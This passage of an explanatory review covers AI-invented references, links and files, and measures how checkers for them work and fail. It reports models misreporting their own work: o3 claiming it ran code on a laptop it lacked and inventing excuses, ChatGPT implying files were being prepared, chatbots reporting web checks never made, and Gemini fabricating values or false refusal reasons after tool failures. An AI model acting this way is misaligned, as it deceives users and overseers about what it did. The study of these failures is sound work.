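| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, 42% of references count as invented under the strict rule and 17% under the looser one. The looser figure is probably closer to the truth, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real. The references counted as invented in the headline range of 11.4% to 56.8% therefore include thousands of real papers that the models described inaccurately.

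Some of the audit's prompts gave the models a list of papers and asked them to choose five, which leaves little to invent. The totals appear to include those answers, which would lower the overall rates. When the models had to come up with recent papers themselves, 74.1% counted as invented under the strict rule. The figure was 55.0% for older, foundational papers.

The gap between recent and foundational papers fits the explanation that models cite from memory, since new papers are rarer in the training data. Invention rates were also higher for less-discussed subjects. Under the strict rule, Naser's models invented 26.6% of references on AI, which is heavily discussed online, and 50.1% on structural engineering. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment published in 2025, found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive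 disorder, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

Naser also claims that models invent references only when asked for them, because none of the 3,030 answers in a control test contained a reference. But the models in that test had instructions not to cite anything, so the result shows that they can follow such an instruction but not what they would do without one.

### How much depends on the matching

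In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a wider range than Naser. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440. Between 14.23% and 94.93% were invalid, depending on the model. Their program searches bibliographic databases and then the web for each title, and accepts a match if the titles are more than 90% similar, which allows for one or two different words in a long title. Almost all references in real papers pass this test. However, a reference that gives a real paper the wrong title fails and is counted as invalid.

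*Citing Less Critically* (2026) asked six models to supply references for passages that needed them, and a database search matched about 70% of those from GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.8, with web search, then checked 100 of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles and judged that 28 were fabricated, 51 were real works under inaccurate titles, and 21 were correct titles that the database search had missed. If that sample is representative, GPT-5.1 invented about 8% of its references, rather than the 30% that went unmatched. For the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, it judged 73 of 100 unmatched titles to be fabricated, which implies that Haiku invented more than 40% of its references. Treating every unmatched reference as invented therefore exaggerates the problem most for the better models.

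A reference that gets a real paper's title or authors wrong is still bad, but readers can often find the paper from the remaining details, which they can't do if the paper was invented.

### Have newer models improved?

Newer models are somewhat less prone to inventing references, but not reliably so. In Naser's audit, GPT-5 mini did much better than GPT-4o mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude 3.5 Haiku under both matching rules.

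The most recent broad test, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), tested the models without search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a fabricated reference, and 31.8% were correct in every detail.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest total fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time. About 20% of the references it did give were fabricated, roughly twice the total rate. The total rate alone therefore makes the model's memory seem better than it is. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer.

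More reasoning may also help. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's references were more verifiable at higher reasoning effort. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no measurements for models released since mid-2026, though some may exist elsewhere. The link rates cover even older models, since the newest model in either test by Rao and colleagues is GPT-5.1.

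### What reaches print

Published papers contain far fewer invented references than raw model output, because authors choose many of their references themselves and check some of the rest. Even so, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references entered four repositories in 2025. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers released before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

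Zhao and colleagues estimated the figure of 146,932 fake references without identifying each one. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to August 2025 and tracked the share they couldn't match to any publication. That share was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so they treated it as the ordinary rate of typing errors and database gaps, and attributed the later rise to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The figure for the whole year assumes that these trends continued until December.

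Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative because their matching allows for spelling and formatting errors, and because they looked only for titles that don't exist. The estimate assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. Some evidence supports this. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, as did fields where such writing was more common. This is a correlation, but changes in the databases alone would not easily explain it.

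Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a separate audit, *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers*, as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the audit found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise since 2023.

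An audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 medical articles, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, the university of one of the audit's co-authors. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 invented references entered PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in just over three years. The methods explain at least part of the gap. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references they judged to be fake, but only those with a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed assigns to each article it lists, and an invented reference may well have none. Practical Neurology also notes that Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of their flagged references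 were truly fake but not how many fakes they missed. Their count is best read as a minimum, and the estimate from Zhao and colleagues as a plausible total that depends on the assumption about the baseline. Both studies place the sharpest increase in or from mid-2024.

Computer science has higher rates per paper. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues and found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and 1.61% in 2025. Most of the earlier period predates widespread use of chatbots, so people evidently produced invalid references without them. Automated counts also need checking by hand. The study's program flagged 2,530 references, but 16 people working for about a month confirmed only 739 as invalid.

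Peer review catches few of these references. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, which had 94 valid responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

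Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, some of which inform the reviews that guide medical care.

Invented references usually make up a small share of a paper's reference list. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, and that papers with mostly unmatched references remained rare. Finding that most of a paper's references exist is therefore weak evidence that they all do. Invented references have also begun to appear in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works that other papers cite, so someone who looks up an invented title may find a listing for it.

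## How can an invented link or reference be caught?

A program can check a link by requesting the address and seeing what the server sends back. Checking a reference takes more work, because the program has to search a database for the publication and decide whether the record it finds matches the reference closely enough. Both checks establish only whether the source exists, and it is harder to check whether the source supports the claim.

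### The link test, step by step

Rao and colleagues released their link test as urlhealth, a free tool that consists of 83 lines of Python code and doesn't need a language model. It handles each address in four steps:

1. It sends a HEAD request, which asks the server for the status of a page without its contents. If the server doesn't accept that kind of request, the tool asks for the whole page.
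2. It reads the status code, a three-digit number in the server's reply. The code 200 means success, and the tool labels the link live.
3. If the code is 404, which means "not found", the tool asks the Wayback Machine for a copy from any date. If there is a copy, the tool labels the link dead, which corresponds to a stale link. If there is none, it labels the link likely hallucinated, or probably invented.
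4. It labels everything else unknown, including refusals, server errors and failed connections.

The published rates of 3% to 13% come from a broader version of this test, which also checked the archive after failed connections and most other error codes. urlhealth labels those cases unknown, so it wrongly flags fewer real links as invented but misses more invented ones. For example, if a model makes up a domain name, no server exists to send a 404, so the tool labels the link unknown.

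### What the link test gets wrong

Many websites block automated visitors, usually with the code 403 ("forbidden") or 429 ("too many requests"). When Rao and colleagues tested links from 32 fields, 6.6% of the addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a 403. Most of these replies came from academic publishers and platforms such as ScienceDirect, MDPI and ResearchGate, so the test works worst on the sources that researchers most want to check.

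Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unknown links in an automated browser, which loads pages much as a person's browser does. The browser reached a real page for 32%, a paywall or robot check for 57%, and a dead page for 11%. They add the first two groups and conclude that 89% of unknown links are live or blocked.

A 403 response doesn't establish that a page exists. A publisher's website may block a program before checking for the page, in which case it would also return 403 for an invented address. Among the links that had returned 403, the browser reached real content for only 16%. For nearly all the others, the audit shows only that the website works, not that the page exists.

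The tool also makes the opposite mistake, labelling a missing page as live. Some servers return the code 200 with a page that says the article can't be found, and others send every unrecognised address to the home page.

It also labels a link live when the link opens a real page about something else. Neralla and colleagues describe fabricated references with real arXiv identifiers that belong to unrelated papers. Rao and colleagues say checking the address would catch these because the address is invalid. This seems mistaken, since a real paper's address works whatever title the model attached to it. To catch the mismatch, a checker has to compare the title on the page with the title the model gave.

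### Does the test count too many inventions or too few?

Gaps in the archive inflate the count of invented links, while archived error pages reduce it. Rao and colleagues reverse these effects when they argue that their rates are lower bounds. They list the gaps among the reasons the rates are too low, and name archived error pages as the only plausible reason they could be too high.

The unknown links are a better argument that the counts are too low, because some of them are dead and were left out. If the browser audit is representative, about 649 of the 29,384 distinct addresses (2.2%) are dead but uncounted. Some of those would be stale and others invented. The rate of non-resolving links is therefore too low, but this doesn't show whether the rate of invented links is too low as well.

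To see how the errors combine, suppose a model gives 1,000 links and no website blocks the test. Fifty of the links never existed, but the server wrongly reports success for 5 of them. Another 40 are stale, and the archive has no copy of 8 of those. The remaining 910 work.

| What the link really is | Number | Test says live | Test says stale | Test says invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never existed | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
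| Stale | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Working | 910 | 910 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | 32 | 53 |

The test flags 53 links as invented, and 45 of them are. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 45/53, or 85%. Its recall, the share of invented links that it catches, is 45/50, or 90%. The measured rate is 5.3% and the true rate is 5.0%, so the measured rate isn't a lower bound in this case. If the archive had missed only a tenth of the stale pages, the test would have flagged 49 links, and the measured rate would have been slightly too low, at 4.9%. The measured rate would equal the true rate if the archive missed one stale page in eight.

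The bias is largest for systems with many stale links. Leaving aside error pages that report success, if the archive missed a fifth of every system's stale pages, the 6.6% of links from OpenAI's deep research agent that were classified as stale would be four-fifths of the true share, 8.25%. The other 1.65 percentage points would have been counted as invented, so the agent's rate of invented links would fall from 3.5% to about 1.9%. The rate for Gemini's agent would fall only from 13.3% to 12.0%. The gap between the two agents would remain, but the lowest rates in the study could be nearly twice the true ones. Rao and colleagues don't measure how well the archive covers the pages in their sample, so the size of the correction is unknown.

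Someone checking a single link that has no archived copy has reason to search for the page's title before concluding that the model made up the link, because the page may have moved.

### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also tested whether models could use urlhealth to correct their own links. They gave three models 435 expert-written questions, web search and urlhealth. Over several rounds, a model could propose links, see the test results and replace the links that failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took four rounds and GPT-5.1 two. Gemini 2.5 Pro never took more than two, because Google's interface didn't allow web search and urlhealth in the same turn, so Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links afterwards.

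The main result compares answers to the same questions with and without the tool. A link "failed" if urlhealth labelled it dead or likely invented.

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links in final answers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

A second set of figures covers all the links the models proposed when the tool was available. These percentages have a different base, so they don't show what the final answers contained.

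| Model | Links proposed | Live | Dead | Likely invented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,829 | 78.0% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,203 | 88.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7,985 | 79.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini have a lower failure rate in their final answers than among the links they proposed, as one would expect if they removed bad links. Claude's failure rate is higher in its final answers, at 0.8% compared with 0.5%. That could happen if Claude dropped many good links, but Rao and colleagues don't explain the increase, and differences of a few tenths of a point probably don't mean much. Their claim of a 79-fold improvement for Gemini is based on a handful of remaining links.

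The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the figures with and without the correction tool may count different sets of addresses. In the main test of these models, the addresses came from the search tools' records, and GPT-5.1 averaged 46 per question. In the correction experiment, it proposed only 11. If the figures without the correction tool were based on the search records, part of the drop comes from leaving out addresses that GPT-5.1 would never have put in an answer.

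The same tool helped to fix the links and then graded them, so any bad link the tool missed counted as a success. A model could in theory lower its failure rate by swapping flagged links for ones the tool can't classify. There is little sign of this, since about 20% of distinct addresses were unclassified in answers written without the tool, compared with 10% to 20% in answers written with it. But because of these unclassified links, a final answer with 0.6% failed links may still contain many that nobody has confirmed.

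In an early trial, GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, called urlhealth but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 invented links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers failed. Giving a model a checker therefore doesn't help much unless the model, or the software around it, acts on the results.

### Looking up a reference

Most reference checkers rely on three large catalogues. Crossref registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles. OpenAlex is an open index of scholarly work, and Semantic Scholar is a free search service covering more than 200 million papers. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents an open-source tool that queries all three and returns a result within seconds.

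A checker first splits the reference into title, authors, year and so on. It then searches for the closest record and scores the match. In his audit, Naser used this formula:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles.

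Whether a checker catches an invented reference can depend on how it scores a small error in the year. ChatGPT gave the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", but the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The titles share 5 of their 11 distinct words if "on-line" and "online" count as the same, so the reference gets 27 points for the title, plus 20 for the author. ChatGPT's year was off by one. If the checker gives no points for a near miss, the total is 47, and the reference counts as invented under both of Naser's rules. If it accepts a difference of one year, the total is 67, and the reference counts as real under the looser rule.

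A low score doesn't prove that a reference was invented either. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored below 65, and it found that 8 were real.

### Why the authors matter more than the title

Neralla and colleagues tested a checker on the AtomGPT website with the 100 invented references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. The checker labelled 66 of them likely hallucinated, 28 partly matched and 6 verified. It caught 94% if a partial match counts as a warning and 66% if it doesn't.

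Most of the fakes could be recognised by their authors' names. On a scale from 0 to 100, author similarity averaged 3.5 for the references labelled likely hallucinated and 8.1 for the partial matches, while title similarity averaged 46 and 94. Neralla and colleagues say that a check of titles alone would have accepted most of the fakes. Their averages suggest that "at least a third" is a safer estimate, but either share would be a serious failure.

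The six misses came from the way the checker combines its scores. The title counts for 60% of the total, the authors for 25% and the journal for 15%. If the checker can't extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title score instead. One fake had a perfect title match, an author score of 33.3 and no journal, so its total was 0.6 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3, just above the threshold of 80 for a verified reference. If the missing journal had counted as zero, the total would have been 68.3, a partial match. The checker couldn't read any author names in two other fakes, and one of them scored 100 on its title alone. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight or refusing to verify any reference whose authors don't match.

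The test contained no real references, so it says nothing about false alarms. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### How often checkers flag real references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents, after checking each one by hand. Of these references, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from works that couldn't be found to wrong authors and faulty DOIs.

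| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Hallucinator's flags were right most often, but 28 of its 57 were still wrong. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document. HalRef may also have been at a disadvantage because its developer built it for papers in one conference's format. But five independent tools each wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, so the problem isn't confined to one program. Badalova and Mayr blame errors in reading references from PDF files, gaps in the databases and incomplete records. They add that detectors of AI-written text are no substitute because they don't search for the cited source.

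Many failed lookups in the large audit by Zhao and colleagues had innocent causes. Their first search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing items that weren't academic works, such as web pages, reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again more carefully reduced it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Databases can also contain the errors that a checker is looking for. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a real paper whose title Semantic Scholar had cut short, so that it no longer matched the arXiv record. In another case, Google Scholar listed a paper from a 2024 conference that had never existed. When checking Google Scholar, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if several papers consistently cited a work with the same title, so an invented reference would pass once enough authors had copied it.

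For these reasons, careful audits use the program only to list suspect references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, started with 904 references that an automated search hadn't matched. It removed those with a credible record elsewhere, and a second reviewer checked the rest in databases, on publishers' pages and through general web searches. It called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches failed and the reference contained demonstrably false details; missing details weren't enough. This standard protects honest authors but will miss some invented references.

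### Why results get worse on real papers

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce both kinds of error. The system reads the reference from the PDF and checks whether it has already verified the same one. If it hasn't, it searches the web and then the scholarly databases. A language model compares the results with the reference under fixed rules. The words of the title must match exactly, but authors' names may vary in form, and the year may differ by up to two between a preprint and the published version. The rules also reject evidence that consists only of another paper's reference list, since that paper may have copied an invented reference.

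They tested the system on two collections. One contained 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes they made by altering real ones. The other contained 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from actual papers. In both, a real paper with the wrong authors counts as fake.

Accuracy was 96.6% on the generated collection and 94.9% on the real one. (Rao and colleagues quote 97% and 90%, apparently from an earlier version.) Accuracy understates the drop in performance, since a program that marked every reference in the real collection as correct would score 86%. Precision fell much further, from 94.7% to 74.9%, so about a quarter of the flags on real papers were false alarms.

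Most of that fall in precision comes from the mix of references. The system wrongly flagged 3.8% of the good references in the generated collection and 5.2% in the real one, which isn't a large difference. But fakes made up 41% of the generated collection and only 14% of the real one, so a larger share of the flags in the real one were false alarms. If 41% of the references in the real papers had been fake, precision there would have been about 93% at the same error rates. If only 1% had been fake, which is still more than most audits of published papers find, precision would have been about 16%, meaning about one flag in six would have been correct.

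General-purpose models had more trouble with real papers. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the good references in the generated collection but 48% of those in the real one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.955 to 0.331. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged more of the good references in the generated collection (94%) than in the real one (26%). When Shi and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that chatbots with web access didn't reliably search even when told to. A chatbot asked whether a reference is real can therefore report a check it never made.

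### Clues in the wording of a reference

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, with no database lookup. Its 27 features include the length of the title, the number of authors and the year. The fakes in his data tended to have fewer and shorter author names and slightly more recent dates. Only 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of real references.

The classifier's AUC was 0.876. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve shows how many fakes a classifier catches at each rate of false alarms. An AUC of 0.876 means that if someone picks one fake and one real reference at random, the classifier has about an 88% chance of giving the fake the higher suspicion score. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

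That figure comes from references by models the classifier had seen in training. When Naser left one model at a time out of the training and tested the classifier on it, the average fell to 0.834. The results ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5, for which the classifier put a third of the pairs in the wrong order. These lower figures are the better guide for a new model, because the classifier probably hasn't seen it.

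The labels in the training data are a bigger problem. Of the references labelled as invented, 58.3% closely matched real papers but were counted as fake under Naser's strict rule. When he had a sample of these checked, most turned out to be real. The classifier has therefore learned partly to recognise careless references, and nobody knows how well it detects references to works that don't exist.

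Naser suggests using the classifier as a first filter, which he estimates would save 40% to 60% of database searches. But the median search in his audit took only 1.2 seconds. For a single paper, it makes more sense to look up every reference and use the classifier, if at all, to decide which ones a person should check first.

### Asking the model again

A model that invents a detail may invent a different one when asked again. Ayush Agrawal and colleagues used this in a 2024 study, as Rao and colleagues recount. They had models produce references and then asked the models who wrote them. The models tended to recall the authors correctly for real references but gave inconsistent lists for fabricated ones. The method needs no database and no access to the model's internals, which made it attractive when few chatbots could search the web.

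Naser found a similar pattern with whole references. He gave each model the same prompt three times. References that appeared in only one of the three answers matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Titles were also more likely to be real when more models produced them. Those from only one model were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for those from two models and 95.6% for those from three or more.

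These results probably overstate how well the method works. If the results include the prompts that supplied a list of papers, some of the agreement comes from copying the list. Models from one company also tend to produce the same references, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

A model can also repeat a fabrication when asked again. Rao and colleagues describe an early case in which ChatGPT returned the same nonexistent titles with different years and PubMed identifiers. Comparing titles alone would have shown perfect agreement. The method can wrongly reject real references too, since more than a quarter of those that appeared only once were genuine. Discarding them would favour famous papers over obscure ones, which are often what a researcher needs help finding. Now that a program can search three catalogues in seconds, asking again is mainly useful for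 works that the catalogues don't cover.

### Does the source support the claim?

An unsupported citation can pass all the tests above because the source is real. To catch one, a checker splits the text into separate claims, opens the source cited for each, finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim.

Rao and colleagues review several systems that check citations. SemanticCite, which Sebastian Haan published in 2025, reads the full text of the source and labels the citation supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, with 84% accuracy. CiteGuard, from Yee Man Choi and colleagues, scored 68% at identifying which paper a passage cites, and people scored 70% on the same test. SemanticCite instead judges whether a given paper supports the passage, so the two scores can't be used to rank the systems. Choi and colleagues also found that a language model judging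 citations without looking anything up had a recall of only 16% to 17%.

On MisCiteBench, a collection of 6,350 incorrect citations from 254 fields, accuracy was nearly perfect when the checker could read the cited paper but fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. Publishers that block link checkers often charge for access too, so checking the link and checking the citation against the paper tend to fail on the same sources. Someone with library access may have to read those papers.

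The usual automatic measure of whether a source supports a claim is also unreliable. It uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. In a 2025 study that Rao and colleagues cite, its scores correlated at only 0.22 with human judgments of citation quality, while CiteEval, a newer measure from that study, reached 0.73. Part of the gap may exist because people also judged whether the source was credible and whether a needed citation was missing.

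Published support rates can also leave out broken links. In the DRBench team's own evaluation, the pages cited by OpenAI's deep research agent supported its claims 78% of the time. Rao and colleagues point out that this evaluation assumes the pages can be opened, and found that 10.1% of the agent's links did not resolve. If the 78% covers only pages that opened, about 70% of all the agent's citations lead to a page that supports the claim (0.78 × 0.899).

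Even a citation that passes the support check may misrepresent where the claim came from. A 2024 study by Jonas Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations from models with retrieval were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model wrote the sentence from memory and then attached a document that happened to match. Such a citation is still useful to a reader who only wants evidence for the sentence. But the support check can't test a model's claim that it learned the fact from the document, and the execution record can show at most whether the model opened the document before writing the sentence.

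## How can a file or action that exists only in the model's text be caught?

Anyone can test a public web link, but checking for a file in a chat product's workspace requires access to that workspace, and checking for a booking requires access to the calendar. A user who sees only the chat can wait a long time for a file or booking that doesn't exist.

### Files that never arrived

PC Gamer's *'I have been fooled'* describes a case, apparently from mid-2025, in which a Reddit user spent 16 days working with ChatGPT on an illustrated book for local children, believing that the chatbot was assembling it in the background. The user then asked on Reddit how to download the result, supposedly 700 pages and 487 MB, but the book did not exist. The file size was believable, at about 0.7 MB per illustrated page, but a model can invent a believable size as easily as it can invent a title.

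The reporter then asked ChatGPT for an illustrated edition of *Moby-Dick*. It produced a downloadable one-page PDF sample with placeholder text in place of pictures. When the reporter asked for the whole book, ChatGPT kept asking about preferences and wrote that "advanced PDF generation tools are temporarily unavailable". So a product that can make files may still claim to be preparing one when it isn't. Some agents now work unattended for hours, so a promise to work in the background can be true, but only a finished file confirms it.

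Sandbox links cause similar confusion. In *I Want To Download This File As Per Below Link*, Datta (2026) asked Microsoft's support forum how to download a file from a Google search address ending in `sandbox:/mnt/data/Cleaned_Report_12_05_2026.xlsx`. Opening that address only searches Google for the path. One adviser guessed that Gemini had written the link and hallucinated the file, but nobody in the thread established which product wrote the link. The date in the file name is the day before the question, so the file could also have been real and expired by then.

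In *how do I download the following link form chatGPT?*, Chatterton (2026) asked the same forum how to retrieve a PDF from a sandbox link that Copilot had supplied. Seven seconds later, the forum's automatic AI answer treated the file as real and suggested pasting the link into the address bar of an application that supports such links. Two readers marked this answer helpful. The thread does not show whether Copilot ever wrote the file.

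Real files can fail in the same way. In *Preventing File Expiration in ChatGPT Sandbox (TTL Workaround)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that finished files expire before anyone downloads them. The suggested workaround is to have ChatGPT set the file's modification time half an hour into the future. Another user tried this and reported that links still failed within a second of appearing, about 70 times in three days. Ordinary expiry is unlikely to be that fast. A download fault or a file that never existed is more likely, but the user could not tell which from the chat window.

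| What happened | What the user sees | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No code ran | A link that fails | The execution record contains no call that writes a file |
| Code ran but hit an error | A link that fails | The record contains the error |
| Code wrote the file, and the workspace then expired | A link that fails, perhaps after working once | The record contains a successful write and the times fit an expiry |
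| The file is still there but the download is broken | A link that fails | A program lists the folder and finds the file |

### o3 and the laptop it didn't have

In April 2025, Transluce reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. Among more than 1,000 conversations, Transluce found 71 in which o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one answer, it described the laptop as a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

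Users who challenged a wrong result often got another fabricated explanation instead of a correction. For example, o3's replies would attribute the error to a slip in copying the output from its computer into the chat. Under that explanation, the answer is wrong, but the false claim that code ran still stands.

Transluce proposed several causes. One was training that rewards correct answers but doesn't reward a model for admitting that it lacks a tool. Another applies especially to reasoning models. The software discarded the model's written reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how o3 had got a number, the model no longer had the reasoning that produced it. It often made up a method instead of admitting this. This plausibly explains the elaborate excuses, but it can't explain the first false claim, which o3 made while its reasoning was still available.

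The 71 conversations don't show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Transluce was looking for it and designed many of them to bring it out. The result is also dated, because the o3 that OpenAI released to the public could run Python, and the company has since taken it out of production.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

A model may also call a real tool, get nothing useful back and answer anyway. Sethi and colleagues tested this by forcing Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned an unusable result. Each question was about an exact value in a fictional internal system, such as a stock level or a patient's latest haemoglobin, so the model couldn't know the answer from training. Retrying gave the same result.

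A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put each response into one of four classes. Suppose the haemoglobin lookup returns an empty result:

- An honest report withholds the value and explains that the lookup returned nothing.
- An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as a rule against sharing medical results.
- A hedged response gives a value with a warning that it may be unreliable.
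- A fabrication gives a value without a warning.

Sethi and colleagues call the second and fourth classes dishonest. The term here describes the response, not a motive. Only one response in 5,111 was hedged. When the model gave a value, it almost never added a warning.

The table shows how often responses were dishonest for each kind of failure. The "plain" prompt contained only the task, while the "use the tool" prompt added an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. Each percentage is based on 86 questions.

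| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest, plain prompt | Dishonest, "use the tool" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as `[REDACTED]` | OK | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | OK | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | OK | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | OK | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | OK | 8.1% | 3.5% |
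| A server error | Error | 1.2% | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 1.2% | 0% |

Whether the tool reported an error mattered most. With the second prompt, no responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, compared with an average of 18.8% when it reported success. The overall rate was 14.1%, but that reflects the test's even mix of failures. A company whose tools nearly always report errors should see far less fabrication than one whose tools return "OK" with an empty field.

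The highest figure, 45.3%, needs some care because Sethi and colleagues count a response as a fabrication if it repeats the unusable content as the answer. "The balance is [REDACTED]" therefore counts the same as an invented balance. A person would probably notice the redacted answer but not the invented one, and a program that passes the answer to another system might detect neither.

Three other models also fabricated more when the prompt told them to rely on the tool. The rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b. The smaller models had higher rates to begin with.

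Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. When they tested three of these prompts, the dishonest rate was 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI. The last two rates come from a simpler test procedure and aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

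### Giving the model a failure to report

Sethi and colleagues compared three changes to the "use the tool" prompt on the same 688 questions.

| Prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.1% |
| Adds an instruction to check the result | 6.5% |
| Replaces the "use the tool" instruction with one to check the result | 4.5% |
| Requires a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before the answer | 0.9% |

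The status line reduced the number of dishonest responses from 97 to 6. Sethi and colleagues argue that it worked because it gave the model something it could report instead of an answer. The other two prompts told the model to check the result but didn't offer an alternative if the check failed.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The winning prompt also lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Those are nearly the same failures as in the test, so the list may partly explain why the prompt won. Testing a prompt with the list but no status line would help separate the two effects.

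The test also can't measure how often the model rejects good results. Every tool result was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. A developer would need to run the same prompt on working tools to find out.

The status line also helped with the framework prompts, though less. It reduced the dishonest rate from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents. For CrewAI, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas that the researchers set aside for the final test.

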